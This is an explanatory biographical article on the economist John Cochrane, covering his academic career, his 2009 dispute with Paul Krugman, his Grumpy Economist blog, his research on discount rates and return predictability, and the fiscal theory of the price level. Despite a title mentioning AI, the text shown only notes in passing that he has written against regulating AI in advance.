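# John Cochrane: career, main ideas in economics, and how he came to write about AI

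## Education, academic posts and the Grumpy Economist blog

John H. Cochrane (born 1957) is an American economist and a senior fellow of the Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford University. Before that he taught at the University of Chicago for thirty years. Other economists know him mainly for research on why stock and bond prices move as much as they do, and for the fiscal theory of the price level, which explains inflation by people's beliefs about a government's ability to pay its debts. A wider public reads his blog, the Grumpy Economist, where he has argued for free markets since 2011. More recently he has written essays against regulating artificial intelligence in advance.

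### From physics to Chicago

Cochrane studied physics at MIT from 1975 to 1979, then switched to economics. He applied to graduate school "on a lark" a month before classes started, as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *John Cochrane on Economic Puzzles and Habits of Mind* (2021). He had been good at physics but had nearly flunked chemistry. He liked electricity and magnetism, where everything follows from a few equations, and he has looked for the same thing in economics ever since. His textbook *Asset Pricing* starts from a single equation, and in his 2023 book on the fiscal theory of the price level he tries to fit all of monetary policy into another.

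By his own account he came to his politics in a similar way. As a boy in Italy he read in a newspaper that the government of Tuscany would pay 1,000 lire for every dead viper, and that farmers had responded by breeding vipers. Later, in a microeconomics class in the 1970s, he saw a diagram of a poor teenage woman's choices under the welfare rules of the time. If she had a child and did not work, the state gave her an apartment and some money. He concluded that people are much alike but face different budget constraints, or limits on what they can afford. Once you think that way, he told Cowen, "you end up as a libertarian". That last step is doubtful, because most economists learn from the same diagrams, and Cochrane agreed in the same conversation that the profession has always leaned left.

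According to his curriculum vitae (Cochrane, 2023), Cochrane was at Berkeley from 1979 to 1985 and received his doctorate there in June 1986. In 1982–83, while a graduate student, he was a junior staff economist for macroeconomics at the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House office that advises the president on the economy. He joined Chicago's economics department in 1985 and was an assistant and then associate professor there until 1994. He then moved to the university's business school, now called Booth, where he had already spent a year as a visitor. When he left in 2015, he was the AQR Capital Management Distinguished Service Professor of Finance.

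The change of department roughly followed a change in his work. His first papers, from 1988 and 1989, are mostly on macroeconomic questions, such as how long changes in national output last and how money growth affects interest rates. Papers on asset prices become frequent from 1991, and he has continued to publish on both subjects since.

He also held several posts in which academic economists judge one another's work. From 1998 to 2003 he was an editor of the *Journal of Political Economy*, Chicago's journal and one of the few where a single paper can make a career. Its editors send submissions to referees and decide which to print. From 1999 to 2007 he directed the Asset Pricing Program of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization that first releases much American economic research as working papers. The program brings the bureau's finance researchers together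 to present and criticize papers. He was then vice president, president-elect and program chair of the American Finance Association, the main society of finance professors, in 2008–09, and its president in 2009–10. His presidential address to the members, "Discount Rates", became one of the central statements of his views on finance.

Cochrane's *Asset Pricing* won the TIAA-CREF Institute's Paul A. Samuelson Award in 2001, and the Econometric Society made him a fellow the same year. He received a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2012 and an honorary doctorate from the University of St. Gallen in 2014. He also won teaching awards at Chicago in 2004 and 2013. In 2023 he received the Bradley Prize, which a conservative foundation awards for public influence as much as for scholarship.

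### The Hoover Institution

Herbert Hoover founded the Hoover Institution at Stanford in 1919, a decade before he became US president, as a collection of documents on the First World War. It still keeps a large archive, but it has also long had resident scholars who write on policy, many of them conservatives or free-market liberals. Its fellows write for officials and newspaper readers as well as for academic journals.

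Cochrane moved to the Hoover Institution gradually. He was a visiting scholar there in the summers of 1990 and 1992, and a nonresident senior fellow from 2012, while he still taught in Chicago. In July 2015, *The rise of Stanford economics*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported that he was moving to Hoover full time and that the economists Raj Chetty and Matt Gentzkow were joining Stanford. He is the Rose-Marie and Jack Anderson Senior Fellow at Hoover, where he has edited several conference volumes on monetary policy with the Stanford economist John Taylor. He kept a fellowship at Booth until 2020, and since 2016 he has been a professor "by courtesy" at Stanford's business school, a title for scholars whose main job is elsewhere on campus.

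### The 2009 dispute with Paul Krugman

The financial crisis had made Cochrane a public figure some years before he moved. Early in 2009 Congress was debating a fiscal stimulus of roughly $800 billion. The idea, which goes back to the British economist John Maynard Keynes in the 1930s, is that when private spending collapses, the government can put people back to work by borrowing and spending. Cochrane argued in *Fiscal Stimulus, Fiscal Inflation or Fiscal Fallacies?* that this was the wrong remedy. He attributed the trouble to a credit crunch and a rush into safe government debt, which he said the Federal Reserve and the Treasury could deal with more easily by buying assets.

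The passage that got the attention listed three fallacies, and Managerial Econ's *Keynes vs. Hayek (Cochrane)* (2009) excerpted it that February. Cochrane wrote that if the government does not print the money it spends, it has to get the money from somewhere, so each extra dollar of public spending "must correspond to one less dollar of private spending". He also argued that investment is spending too, so steering money from savers to shoppers does not help, and that stimulus works only if people ignore the future taxes that will pay off the debt.

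Paul Krugman, a Princeton economist and *New York Times* columnist who had won the Nobel prize the year before, thought the first of these was an elementary mistake. In a later paper quoted by the economist Bill Mitchell, Krugman discusses Cochrane's essay and traces the error to the accounting identity that total spending must equal total income. That identity holds at every level of income. If the government borrows and spends $100 billion when everyone already has a job and output cannot rise, private spending has to fall by $100 billion. If there are idle workers and factories, output and income can rise, and the saving that buys the new government bonds can come out of the new income. Krugman had the stronger argument on this point, because the identity is consistent with both outcomes and can't be used to predict which will happen.

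In September Krugman widened his attack to the whole profession in a *New York Times Magazine* essay, "How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?" In a passage that the Atlanta Fed's *Economists got it wrong, but why?* (2009) reprinted, he wrote that economists "mistook beauty, clad in impressive-looking mathematics, for truth" and had ignored the things that can go wrong in an economy. They had also counted on the Federal Reserve to manage any recession, but the Fed had now cut interest rates almost to zero and, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Blind Sided* summarized his argument, had no ammunition left. Krugman wanted economists to allow for irrational investors and malfunctioning markets, and to return to Keynes to explain recessions.

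Cochrane, by then president of the American Finance Association, replied on September 16 with an angry essay, *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* (2009). He compared Krugman to a scientist who denies that HIV causes AIDS, and said that anyone who believed the Keynesian argument should consider the swindler Bernie Madoff a hero, since Madoff took money from people who were saving it and gave it to people who would spend it.

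Besides the insults, Cochrane made substantive arguments. The efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices already reflect what people know, so nobody can reliably predict where they will go next. He wrote that it therefore makes no sense to fault the theory for a failure to predict the crash. Wild swings in prices don't refute it either, because investors' willingness to bear risk may also swing. He also argued that if bankers are irrational, so are their regulators, who face political pressure as well and are easily captured by industries. He claimed only that government control of markets "has always been much worse", not that markets are perfect.

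On stimulus, he turned to the third of his fallacies, which is a much better argument than the first. The economist Robert Barro had shown that, under certain assumptions, people who see the government borrow will expect higher taxes later and save to pay them, which cancels the effect of the spending. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence. Cochrane granted that its assumptions are "obviously not true", but said it forces anyone who believes in stimulus to say exactly which assumption fails and by how much. That is a claim about behavior, which evidence can test. But he had not entirely dropped the old accounting argument. He still complained that Keynesians need people to consume more, invest more and pay more taxes out of "the same income", although the dispute is about whether income stays the same.

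He also denied ever having said that government spending can never raise employment. Krugman's "under any circumstances" went too far, because Cochrane's February essay allowed that money dropped from helicopters would raise demand before it led to inflation. But for spending financed by borrowing, his sentence about one less dollar of private spending comes close to saying what he denied.

The charge that gave Cochrane the most trouble was that most macroeconomists had come to believe that a severe recession was not even a danger, and that some of the world's most liquid markets could not break down. The Belfer Center's *Why Did Economists Get It So Wrong?*, a piece from Harvard in support of Krugman, made this charge while conceding that economists can almost never time recessions. Cochrane replied that a generation of economists had studied bank runs and short-term debt, and that Krugman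 had not read them. "Hello, Paul, where have you been for the last 30 years?" he wrote of the call for models that included more market flaws. That research did exist, but it had little place in the models central banks used for forecasting, and Cochrane himself complained that Washington ignored modern macroeconomics.

The journal *Economic Affairs* published the reply in 2011. In a note about it on his website, *Why did Paul Krugman get it so wrong?* (2011), Cochrane acknowledged that some people had criticized him for not explaining the alternative. He said that doing so would take a much bigger essay.

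Krugman had hinted that his opponents held their views for the sake of Wall Street pay and "sabbaticals at the Hoover institution". Cochrane called this ridiculous. He had spent two summers at Hoover by then, the second one seventeen years earlier. He took a job there in 2015, but that is not evidence about his motives in 2009.

### The blog and the broadcasts

Cochrane also complained about Krugman's use of a remark he had made about carpenters in Nevada. The remark came from a Bloomberg article. Cochrane said he had spent about ten hours explaining basic economics to the reporter, who he said was only hunting for embarrassing quotes, and he wrote that he would not do that again. A little over two years later he had the Grumpy Economist blog, where he could publish without going through a reporter.

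The archive of Cochrane's *The Grumpy Economist* (2024) begins with six posts in December 2011. He marked the blog's first birthday, along with its millionth hit, on January 10, 2013, so he seems to have counted from January 2012, when he began posting in earnest. The name came from his children, after he had ranted too often at the dinner table, though he insists that he is not really grumpy.

Cochrane said in INOMICS's *Economics Blogging Tips From John H. Cochrane* that much of his blog's early attention came when Paul Krugman and the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong regularly called him stupid or corrupt. Being one of the people they insulted, he said, "actually gave me a lot of credibility". He reckoned that a tweet lasts five minutes, an op-ed a week, a blog post two weeks, and a really good academic article ten years. He was most pleased when academic papers cited the blog.

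Cochrane also used the blog to try out work before journals published it. In January 2013 he posted a draft of *Is Finance Too Big?*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and predicted that the editors would make him shorten it and tone it down. The draft opens with mock complaints about $150 billion a year spent on advertising, thousands of kinds of light fixture when ten should be enough, and finance professors earning nearly half a million dollars. He argued that anyone can look at an industry and declare it too big, but economists are supposed to ask a more precise question. The journal published a revised version that May under the calmer title "Finance: Function Matters, not Size".

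By February 2024 the old site held 1,360 posts, 203 of them from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The labels on the posts give some idea of his interests. Among specific subjects, monetary policy was the most common, with 356 posts. Regulation had 276, slightly more than inflation and seven times as many as the fiscal theory, so he had been writing about regulators steadily for more than a decade.

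Cochrane moved to the newsletter service Substack in December 2023, according to his notice reprinted in *Recommended by Chris Ball*. For a while afterward, he used the old site to post links to the new one.

Cochrane also appears in two Hoover Institution series. The Economic Strategy Group's *John H. Cochrane* describes *GoodFellows* as a video and podcast discussion with the historian Niall Ferguson and H.R. McMaster, a retired general and former national security adviser. In *The Grumpy Economist Weekly Rant*, Cochrane speaks alone to a camera for a few minutes. The September 1, 2026, episode, *What Surging Interest Rates Are Telling Us*, runs four and a half minutes and comes with a transcript and a link to a post on his Substack. In it, he considers several possible reasons why long-term interest rates were rising around the world, from expected inflation to fear of government debt,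 and ends by saying that he does not know which is right.

### Present value and the discount rate

Those interest rates are connected to the present-value arithmetic that underlies nearly all of Cochrane's research. The present value of a stream of future payments is what it is worth today, and the discount rate is the yearly rate used to convert the payments into that value.

Take a promise of $100, due in one year, and a discount rate of 5%. The present value is 100 ÷ 1.05, or $95.24. To check this, put $95.24 in an account that pays 5%: after a year it has earned $4.76, and the balance is $100. When payments arrive over many years, the rule is to divide each one by 1.05 once for every year of waiting, and then add up the results. In symbols, with payments X₁, X₂ and so on, and a discount rate r:

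PV = X₁/(1 + r) + X₂/(1 + r)² + X₃/(1 + r)³ + …

An investor's discount rate is the return he or she requires to hold an asset. Someone who finds a promise of $100 in a year risky will require more than 5%, and so will pay less than $95.24. At 10%, the promise is worth $90.91.

If the price of the promise falls from $95.24 to $90.91, investors may now expect a payment of about $95.45 instead of the full $100 and still require a 5% return. Or they may still expect the full $100 but now require 10%. Nobody can tell which from the price alone.

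## Why asset prices move: his work in finance

In much of his work in finance, Cochrane tries to find out whether stock prices move because investors expect different dividends or because they require a different return. He concludes that, for the market as a whole, swings in prices relative to dividends come almost entirely from changes in the required return. Most economists in the 1970s would have guessed that they came from changes in expected dividends.

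### One equation for every asset

Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the first chapter of his textbook *Asset Pricing* (2001), starts with an investor who is deciding whether to buy a little more of an asset. Buying means consuming less today and more later. She should keep buying until the satisfaction she gives up today equals the satisfaction she expects to gain, and that condition gives the price:

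p = E(mx)

Here p is the price today and x is the payoff, which for a stock is next year's price plus the dividend. E is the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The remaining symbol, m, is the stochastic discount factor: how much the investor values an extra dollar in each possible future, compared with an extra dollar now. In full,

m = β u′(c₁)/u′(c₀)

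where c₀ and c₁ are her consumption today and next year, u′(c) is the satisfaction she gets from one more unit of consumption, and β is a number a little below one that stands for impatience. An extra dollar matters more to people when they are poor, so m is high in a recession and low in a boom.

Suppose a boom and a recession are equally likely, and m is 0.7 in the boom and 1.2 in the recession. A safe promise of $100 is then worth $95. A stock that pays $120 in the boom and $80 in the recession also pays $100 on average, but it is worth only ½ × 0.7 × 120 + ½ × 1.2 × 80 = $90. It is worth less because it pays less in the recession, when people most need the money. At that price, its expected return is 11%, against about 5% on the safe promise. An asset that pays $80 in the boom and $120 in the recession is worth $100, so its expected return is zero. This asset works like home insurance,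 which people buy even when its expected return is zero or negative because it pays them after a loss such as a fire.

A payoff can therefore vary widely and still earn no risk premium, as long as the variation is unrelated to how well off the investor is.

Nobody observes m directly, and the simplest way to measure it, from consumption data, fails badly. Over fifty postwar years, American stocks returned about 9% a year after inflation and Treasury bills about 1%. Consumption was so steady that a premium this large makes sense only if investors have a risk-aversion coefficient of 50. Someone that cautious would give up almost 9% of her consumption to avoid a coin toss that might raise or lower it by 10%. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle. Cochrane adds that consumption and stock returns are only weakly correlated, which raises the required coefficient to 250. He concludes that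 either people are far more risk averse than economists had thought, stockholders were lucky, or something is deeply wrong with the model.

### What high prices forecast

If a stock's dividends grow at a constant rate g forever and investors discount them at a rate r, the present-value sum simplifies to

price/dividend = 1/(r − g)

With r at 7% and g at 2%, the stock sells for 20 times its dividend. If r falls to 6%, the ratio rises to 25, so the price rises 25% with no news about dividends. The ratio also rises to 25 if r stays at 7% and g rises to 3%. The price jump is the same either way, but after the fall in r new buyers earn 6% a year instead of 7%, while after the rise in g they still earn 7% and dividends grow faster. Economists can find out which case is typical by looking at what has followed high prices in the past.

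In real markets r and g change every year, so Cochrane uses John Campbell and Robert Shiller's 1988 approximation of the formula. When prices are high relative to dividends, dividends later grow unusually fast, returns are later unusually low, or the price-dividend ratio stays high, which in the limit means a bubble. This is an accounting relationship, so the shares of the ratio's variation that these three account for have to add up to 100%.

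In *Explaining the Variance of Price-Dividend Ratios* (1992), Cochrane found that changing forecasts of discount rates must account for the bulk of the variation in those ratios. On his website, he puts it more bluntly, attributing all of the variation to returns and none to dividend growth. A later chapter of the textbook, *Expected Returns in the Time Series and Cross Section*, reprints his estimates from the early 1990s for New York Stock Exchange shares, looking fifteen years ahead. After inflation, returns account for 138% of the variance, with a standard error of 32 percentage points, and dividend growth accounts for −34%. The dividend figure is negative because dividends grew slightly more slowly after high prices, whereas faster growth would have helped explain those prices. Low returns had to make up the difference, which pushed their percentage above 100. Without the inflation adjustment,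 returns account for 85% and dividend growth for 30%.

He returned to the question in his presidential address, *Discount Rates* (2011). The basic regression there asks how much the dividend yield (dividends divided by price) helps to forecast the return on stocks over Treasury bills. He had run the same regression for the textbook and for a 2007 paper, each time on different years:

| Data | Years ahead | Coefficient | R² |
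|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1996 (textbook) | 1 | 5.3 | 0.15 |
| 1947–1996 (textbook) | 5 | 33 | 0.60 |
| 1926–2004 (2007 paper) | 1 | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| 1947–2009 (address) | 1 | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| 1947–2009 (address) | 5 | 20.6 | 0.28 |

A coefficient of 3.8 means that when the dividend yield is one percentage point higher, the next year's return is on average 3.8 points higher. The R² is only 0.09, meaning that the forecast captures 9% of the variation in returns, but the forecasts themselves have a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points, not far below the average premium on stocks. Over fifteen years, return forecasts account for 101% of the variation in the dividend yield. The shares for dividend growth and for a bubble are both close to zero.

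The forecasts in the table are also fragile. Adding thirteen years of data cut the five-year R² by more than half. The dividend yield moves so slowly that Cochrane wrote that there were really only "three postwar data points": low prices before the boom of the early 1960s, high prices before the poor 1970s, and low prices again before the long boom that followed.

His best reply to that worry is that other markets show the same pattern. High house prices relative to rents have been followed by low returns on houses, not by faster growth in rents. The coefficient is nearly equal to the one for stocks. Investors have also profited, on average, from investing in foreign countries when interest rates there were unusually high, although under the old theory the currency would fall and cancel the gain.

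Cochrane and Monika Piazzesi found something similar for government bonds in "Bond Risk Premia" (2005). They used forward rates, the interest rates that investors can lock in today for loans that begin in the future. As Cochrane summarizes the work, forward rates of every maturity help forecast the return on bonds of each maturity, and the forecasts rise and fall almost together. A single combination of forward rates describes 99.9% of the variation in expected returns.

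The claim about stocks applies to the ratio of price to dividend. Cochrane (2015), in *The sources of stock market fluctuations*, a blog post, points out that only half of the variance of yearly returns comes from risk premiums. If a company's dividend and share price both rise 10%, its owners have made money, but that ratio has not changed. Over the very long run, dividends account for all of the variation in the market's value. Single companies also differ from the market as a whole. The textbook cites work by Tuomo Vuolteenaho in which expected cash flows explain as much as half of the variation in a firm's value relative to its accounting value. Much of that variation is particular to each firm and averages out in an index.

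### The dog that did not bark

Other economists soon objected that the return forecasts might be a statistical accident. The dividend yield moves slowly, and a jump in prices raises this year's return while lowering the yield. In a short sample, this combination biases the forecasting coefficient upward. Robert Stambaugh calculated that the chance of getting a result this strong by luck was about 15%, not the 2% to 6% given by the usual formulas.

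Cochrane accepted the correction in *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2007) but argued that his critics had tested only half of their hypothesis. The ratio of prices to dividends varies, so if it does not forecast returns, it must forecast dividend growth. He simulated 50,000 stock market histories in which returns are unpredictable and dividend growth is predictable. The return coefficient was at least as large as the real one in 22% of them, so that coefficient alone does not show that returns are predictable. But dividend growth looked as unpredictable as it does in the real data in fewer than 2% of the histories. The title compares this missing dividend predictability to the dog in a Sherlock Holmes story whose silence is a clue.

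The test is clever and its logic is sound, but the 2% depends on how quickly the dividend yield returns to normal. Cochrane's main estimate implies that half of any deviation disappears in about eleven years. With a half-life of 69 years, which he considers the upper limit of a sensible view of the world, the figure rises to about 6%. That limit seems fair, though less than a century of data provides little evidence about it.

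Erik Hjalmarsson and Tamás Kiss later argued that dividend growth adds nothing to tests based on likelihood, a standard statistical measure of how well a hypothesis fits the data. Cochrane (2021) replied in *The Dog and the Straw Man*, repeating that a complete hypothesis has to give consistent values for both return and dividend predictability. Ribeiro (2002) had raised a different objection, with evidence that expected dividend growth changes and that prices are related to it. Cochrane's answer to such findings is that if something other than the dividend yield forecasts faster long-run dividend growth, it must also forecast higher returns, because otherwise the yield itself would have moved.

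Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested whether an investor could have used these findings. At each date, they ran the regression on only the data available by then, forecast the next return, and compared that forecast with the average of past returns. The average was often more accurate. Cochrane confirmed this with his own data. He then simulated a world in which discount rates cause all the movement in the dividend yield. Even there, the regression did as badly as in reality, or worse, in 30% to 40% of the simulated histories, and it beat the average in only about a fifth of them. Cochrane therefore agrees with Goyal and Welch that the relationship is too poorly measured to trade on, but their result does not show that returns are unpredictable.

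### Habit and recessions

If discount rates do move this much, something has to move them. Cochrane and Campbell, a Harvard economist, proposed an explanation in "By Force of Habit" (1999). They assumed that people measure their consumption, C, against a habit, X, which is the level they have grown used to. Satisfaction comes only from the surplus above it:

u = (C − X)^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

The constant γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption declines. Habit adjusts slowly, roughly as a long moving average of past consumption. It depends on everyone's consumption, so people don't consider how their own spending will change it.

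With these preferences, a person's aversion to a risk of a given percentage size is γC/(C − X). If γ = 2, a household that consumes 100 with a habit of 90 has a risk aversion of 2 × 100/10 = 20. If a recession then cuts its consumption by 5%, to 95, before the habit adjusts, its risk aversion nearly doubles to 2 × 95/5 = 38. Stocks may be no riskier than before, but the household now requires a higher return to hold them, so their price has to fall. In the recovery, consumption rises further above habit, risk aversion declines and prices rise. Campbell and Cochrane also made habit adjust in a way that keeps the safe interest rate constant, because the price swings in the data come from risk premiums, not interest rates.

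Bekaert and colleagues (2009) credit the model with accounting for a large equity premium, big swings in returns and price-dividend ratios, and the predictability of returns over long horizons. But it still requires very high risk aversion, as in the equity premium puzzle, with values of 20 and 38.

The 2008 crisis was a good test of the model, because the model wasn't designed to explain it. In *Discount Rates*, Cochrane compared stock prices with the surplus of consumption over habit from 1990 to 2010, and the two collapsed together. He called the general pattern "remarkably good". But the model, taken literally, implies that the surplus determines the price-dividend ratio exactly, and he conceded that this is easy to reject. Prices may also swing because the economy becomes more uncertain in bad times, a possibility that Bekaert and colleagues examine alongside risk aversion. Cochrane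 had already written in *The Dog That Did Not Bark* that measurable changes in volatility don't seem to account for most of the swings.

### Shiller and the behavioral reading

Shiller, a Yale economist, had argued in 1981 that stock prices move far too much to be sensible forecasts of dividends. Economists called this excess volatility, and many took it as proof that markets are irrational. Cochrane argues that excess volatility is the same fact as return predictability. If a price is too high today, returns will be too low later, when the price comes back down. So he and Shiller can agree about the data but disagree about what investors were thinking, such as whether investors in early 2000 were too optimistic or were content with a low return.

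Prices alone cannot show whether investors dislike risk or misjudge its probability. The stock in the earlier example was worth $90 because investors disliked its losses in a recession. Someone who didn't mind risk, but wrongly put the chance of a recession at 63% instead of 50%, would also pay $90. Cochrane proves the general version of this and concludes that it is "pointless to argue 'rational' versus 'behavioral' in the abstract". A theory has to tie discount rates or mistaken beliefs to data other than prices. In a footnote, he lists his own habit model among those that could go under either label.

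Surveys that ask investors what they expect are another source of data. Cochrane admits that the surveys are "certainly unsettling", but he doubts that people use the word "expect" as statisticians do, because their forecasts may already give extra weight to the outcomes they fear. He may be right, but he is setting aside the most direct evidence about beliefs, and consumption data fit his own theory only loosely.

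He is more persuasive about when required returns change. They rise in recessions, and in 2008 they rose together for stocks and corporate bonds. A typical investor asked that December why he was ignoring such high premiums might have answered, "that's nice, but I'm about to lose my job". Cochrane asks whether it can be a coincidence that people become irrationally pessimistic just when the economy is in a tailspin. It need not be a coincidence, since bad news can make people irrationally pessimistic as well as leave them too poor to take risks.

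A third group of economists blames banks and funds that had borrowed heavily and had to sell. During the crisis, assets with identical payoffs traded at different prices, which is hard to explain without something like this forced selling. Cochrane replied that those gaps were small compared with the overall fall in prices, and that anyone could have bought stocks through a cheap index fund.

As of 2026, economists still haven't settled what causes the price swings, and Cochrane now works mostly on other questions. The recent papers on his research page, which has entries up to March 2026, are nearly all about inflation and monetary policy. In that work he values government debt much as he once valued stocks.

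## Government debt and inflation: the fiscal theory of the price level

According to the fiscal theory of the price level, people own government debt because they expect primary surpluses, just as they own shares because they expect dividends. A primary surplus is tax revenue minus spending other than interest on the debt. When shareholders lose faith in a company's dividends, they sell and the share price falls. Similarly, when people lose faith in the government's surpluses, they try to swap their dollars and Treasury bonds for houses, shares or groceries, which causes inflation by reducing what a dollar can buy.

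### The debt valuation equation

In *Inflation* (2026), a short booklet for general readers, Cochrane starts with the case in which all government debt comes due within one period:

B/P = expected present value of primary surpluses

B is the debt in dollars. It includes money, which Cochrane treats as government debt that comes due instantly. P is the price level, so B/P is what the debt is worth in goods. With s for each year's surplus, adjusted for inflation, and β = 1/(1 + r) for a year of discounting, the full equation is

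Bₜ₋₁/Pₜ = Eₜ(sₜ + βsₜ₊₁ + β²sₜ₊₂ + …)

The government issued this debt in the past, so B can't change today. The right-hand side depends on what people believe about future budgets, so only P can adjust.

Suppose the debt is 100 and people expect surpluses worth 100. The price level is then 1. If they come to expect surpluses worth only 80, the price level rises to 1.25, because 100/1.25 = 80. The government still pays bondholders every dollar it promised, but those dollars buy a fifth less.

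In *Inflation and Debt* (2011), an essay for *National Affairs*, Cochrane described how doubts about future taxes can cause inflation. When a bond matures, its owner receives dollars and normally buys another bond. If she doubts that taxes will ever take those dollars out of circulation, she buys something else. Spending only passes the dollars to another person, so when many bondholders do this, they bid up prices until the debt is worth no more in real terms than the budget surpluses people expect.

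Deficits don't have to cause inflation in this theory. Suppose the government runs a one-time deficit of 10 and people expect it to raise later surpluses by 0.50 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra surpluses are worth 10, so the price level stays at 1. If people expect no repayment, the present value of surpluses drops from 100 to 90 and the price level rises to 1.11. Cochrane thinks deficits and inflation rarely move together because governments usually repay.

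The discount rate matters too, as it does for stocks. A surplus of 5 a year, starting next year, is worth 100 at 5% but 80 at 6.25%. The higher rate would raise the price level to 1.25, even with no news about taxes or spending.

In the example, prices jump overnight, which they don't do in real life. One reason is long-term debt. Bonds that come due many years from now can fall in price today, so the market value of the debt drops to 80 while the price level stays at 1, and the inflation comes later. Prices are also sticky, meaning firms change them only now and then. Inflation then runs above the interest rate for a few years, and bondholders lose a little at a time.

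In *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions* (2025), Cochrane simulated a deficit of 1% of GDP that the government never repays, with the central bank leaving interest rates unchanged. In the simulation, year-over-year inflation rises for about a year and then fades. No rate increase is needed to stop it, because the deficit no longer pushes prices up once they have risen enough to wipe out the unpaid debt.

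### What Cochrane added

Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Michael Woodford developed the modern theory in the early 1990s. Leeper asked whether the central bank or the legislature changes its policy when their plans conflict. The central bank can control inflation if the legislature always raises enough in taxes to repay the debt; otherwise, the price level has to adjust. Sims and Woodford showed that the theory could determine prices even when the central bank fixes an interest rate and lets the quantity of money vary.

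Cochrane's first major paper on the subject, "A Frictionless View of U.S. Inflation" (1998), applied the theory to the postwar United States and left out any special demand for money. A 2001 paper in *Econometrica* added long-term debt and showed when news of future deficits causes inflation immediately rather than later. "Money as Stock" (2005) used the comparison with shares to defend the equation against its critics. His 2023 book, *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level*, combined this work with the sticky-price models that central banks use.

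*The Economist* listed the book among the best of 2023. Edward Chancellor reviewed it for Reuters under the headline "A flawed but useful economic model for a bleak age", and Ricardo Nunes reviewed it in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in March 2025. Still, Cochrane admits in the preface to his booklet that the theory "has not gained the traction that I had hoped".

The booklet grew out of a lecture Cochrane gave at the Swiss National Bank in October 2025, in which he argued that monetarism no longer applies. The lecture series honors Karl Brunner, whom Schlegel (2025), in *Ninth Karl Brunner Distinguished Lecture*, called a leading figure in monetarism.

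### Money, interest rates and the quiet 2010s

Monetarists hold that prices depend on the quantity of money. On that view, it should make no difference whether the Federal Reserve hands out new dollars or uses them to buy Treasury bonds, since the quantity of money rises either way. In the fiscal theory it matters a great deal, because buying bonds only swaps one kind of government debt for another. Cochrane compared this to taking away someone's red M&Ms, giving him green ones and expecting his diet to change.

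The Fed has since tried both. Between 2007 and 2014 it bought bonds and raised bank reserves, the deposits that banks keep at the Fed, from about $50 billion to $2.8 trillion. Inflation barely moved. From February 2020 to December 2021 it raised reserves again, from $1.7 trillion to $4.2 trillion, but this time the new money paid for checks the Treasury was sending to households, and inflation rose sharply.

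Monetarists reply that a broader measure of money, M2, which includes the public's bank deposits, grew much faster in the second episode. Cochrane answers that the Fed doesn't control M2. This is a fair objection to monetarism as a complete theory, but it doesn't show that M2 growth was an unreliable warning sign of inflation.

Most central bankers think instead in terms of interest rates. When the rate is below inflation, people borrow and spend, and inflation rises. When the rate is above inflation, spending and inflation fall. Cochrane boils this down to one line, in which people expect last year's inflation to continue:

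this year's inflation = last year's inflation − k × (interest rate − last year's inflation)

If k is 0.5 and prices are falling by 1% a year when the interest rate gets stuck at zero, they fall by 1.5% the next year and 2.25% the year after. This is the deflation spiral that many economists feared after 2008.

In the new-Keynesian models that academics have preferred since the 1990s, people look ahead instead of back. With the same k, deflation of 1% shrinks to 0.67% and then to 0.44%. But many starting points fit these models equally well, so if the interest rate is stuck, inflation could jump around for no reason. The fiscal theory picks out the one starting point at which the debt is worth what people expect the government to repay.

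Interest rates stayed near zero for about seven years in America, 14 in Europe and 27 in Japan, and inflation stayed low and calm in all three. Cochrane concludes that the two other views "are falsified", which is too strong. The long calm is good evidence against the spiral, at least in its simple form, but a spiral also wouldn't start if people kept expecting 2% inflation whatever happened. New-Keynesians can also say that people expected central banks to return to normal policy eventually. Cochrane finds this far-fetched, especially for Japan, where expectations about 2025 would have had to hold inflation steady in 1994.

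His own theory also has a gap here. In it, if Congress does nothing, a rise in interest rates can lower inflation for a while when government debt is long-term, but inflation is higher later. Sims called this "stepping on a rake". Cochrane is still looking for a simple model in which higher rates lower inflation the way central bankers believe they do. According to his list of papers, *Research*, he was revising one attempt in April 2026.

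### The 2011 warning

The calm was awkward for Cochrane too, because he had warned of inflation. In October 2009, in *Understanding fiscal and monetary policy in 2008-2009*, he asked whether America was headed for a fiscal inflation. In the 2011 essay, he wrote that substantial inflation "could break out in America in the next few years".

The government then owed about $14 trillion and was borrowing another $1.5 trillion a year. Half of its debt would come due within two and a half years, so it had to find buyers for about $6.5 trillion of bonds every year. If those buyers began to doubt that there would be later buyers, they might leave at once. Cochrane called this a run on the dollar. It would be like a bank run but take a year or two, and the Fed could do almost nothing about it. Higher interest rates could also set it off, since each extra percentage point would eventually add $140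 billion a year to the deficit.

Inflation stayed low for the next ten years, which Cochrane attributes to low interest rates. The government's borrowing rate was often negative after adjusting for inflation, and a low discount rate makes even small expected surpluses worth a lot. In *The Fiscal Roots of Inflation* (2019), he found that discount rates account for much of the variation in inflation and help explain why persistent deficits often don't cause it. He later estimated that they account for about two thirds of the variation from the end of the Second World War to 2020.

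This is consistent with the essay, in which Cochrane had named higher interest rates as a danger. He had also called his scenario "a warning, not a forecast". He gave no date, so the warning couldn't turn out to be wrong, and the inflation of 2021 does little to vindicate it. That inflation also differed from the one he had described, because his scenario included financial chaos and a new recession, while the economy was booming in 2021.

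He still worries about short-term debt. In his September 2026 broadcast for the Hoover Institution, he noted that the Treasury planned to buy back long-term bonds and issue short-term ones, which governments also do on the way to a debt crisis. He said he hoped that was not the case this time.

### The inflation of 2021–23

During the pandemic the US government spent nearly $5 trillion, mostly as checks to people and businesses, and the Fed created about $3 trillion to help pay for it. Inflation began rising rapidly early in 2021, and the Fed left interest rates at zero for another year. Inflation peaked at about 9% in mid-2022, with rates still far below it, and then fell to about 3% without a recession.

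Cochrane anticipated some of this. In April 2021 he and Kevin Hassett published an article called "Inflation: The Ingredients Are in the Pot, and the Fire Is On". By that December, according to Cochrane's summary of another article, he was asking what anyone had expected after the government dropped $5 trillion of debt from helicopters.

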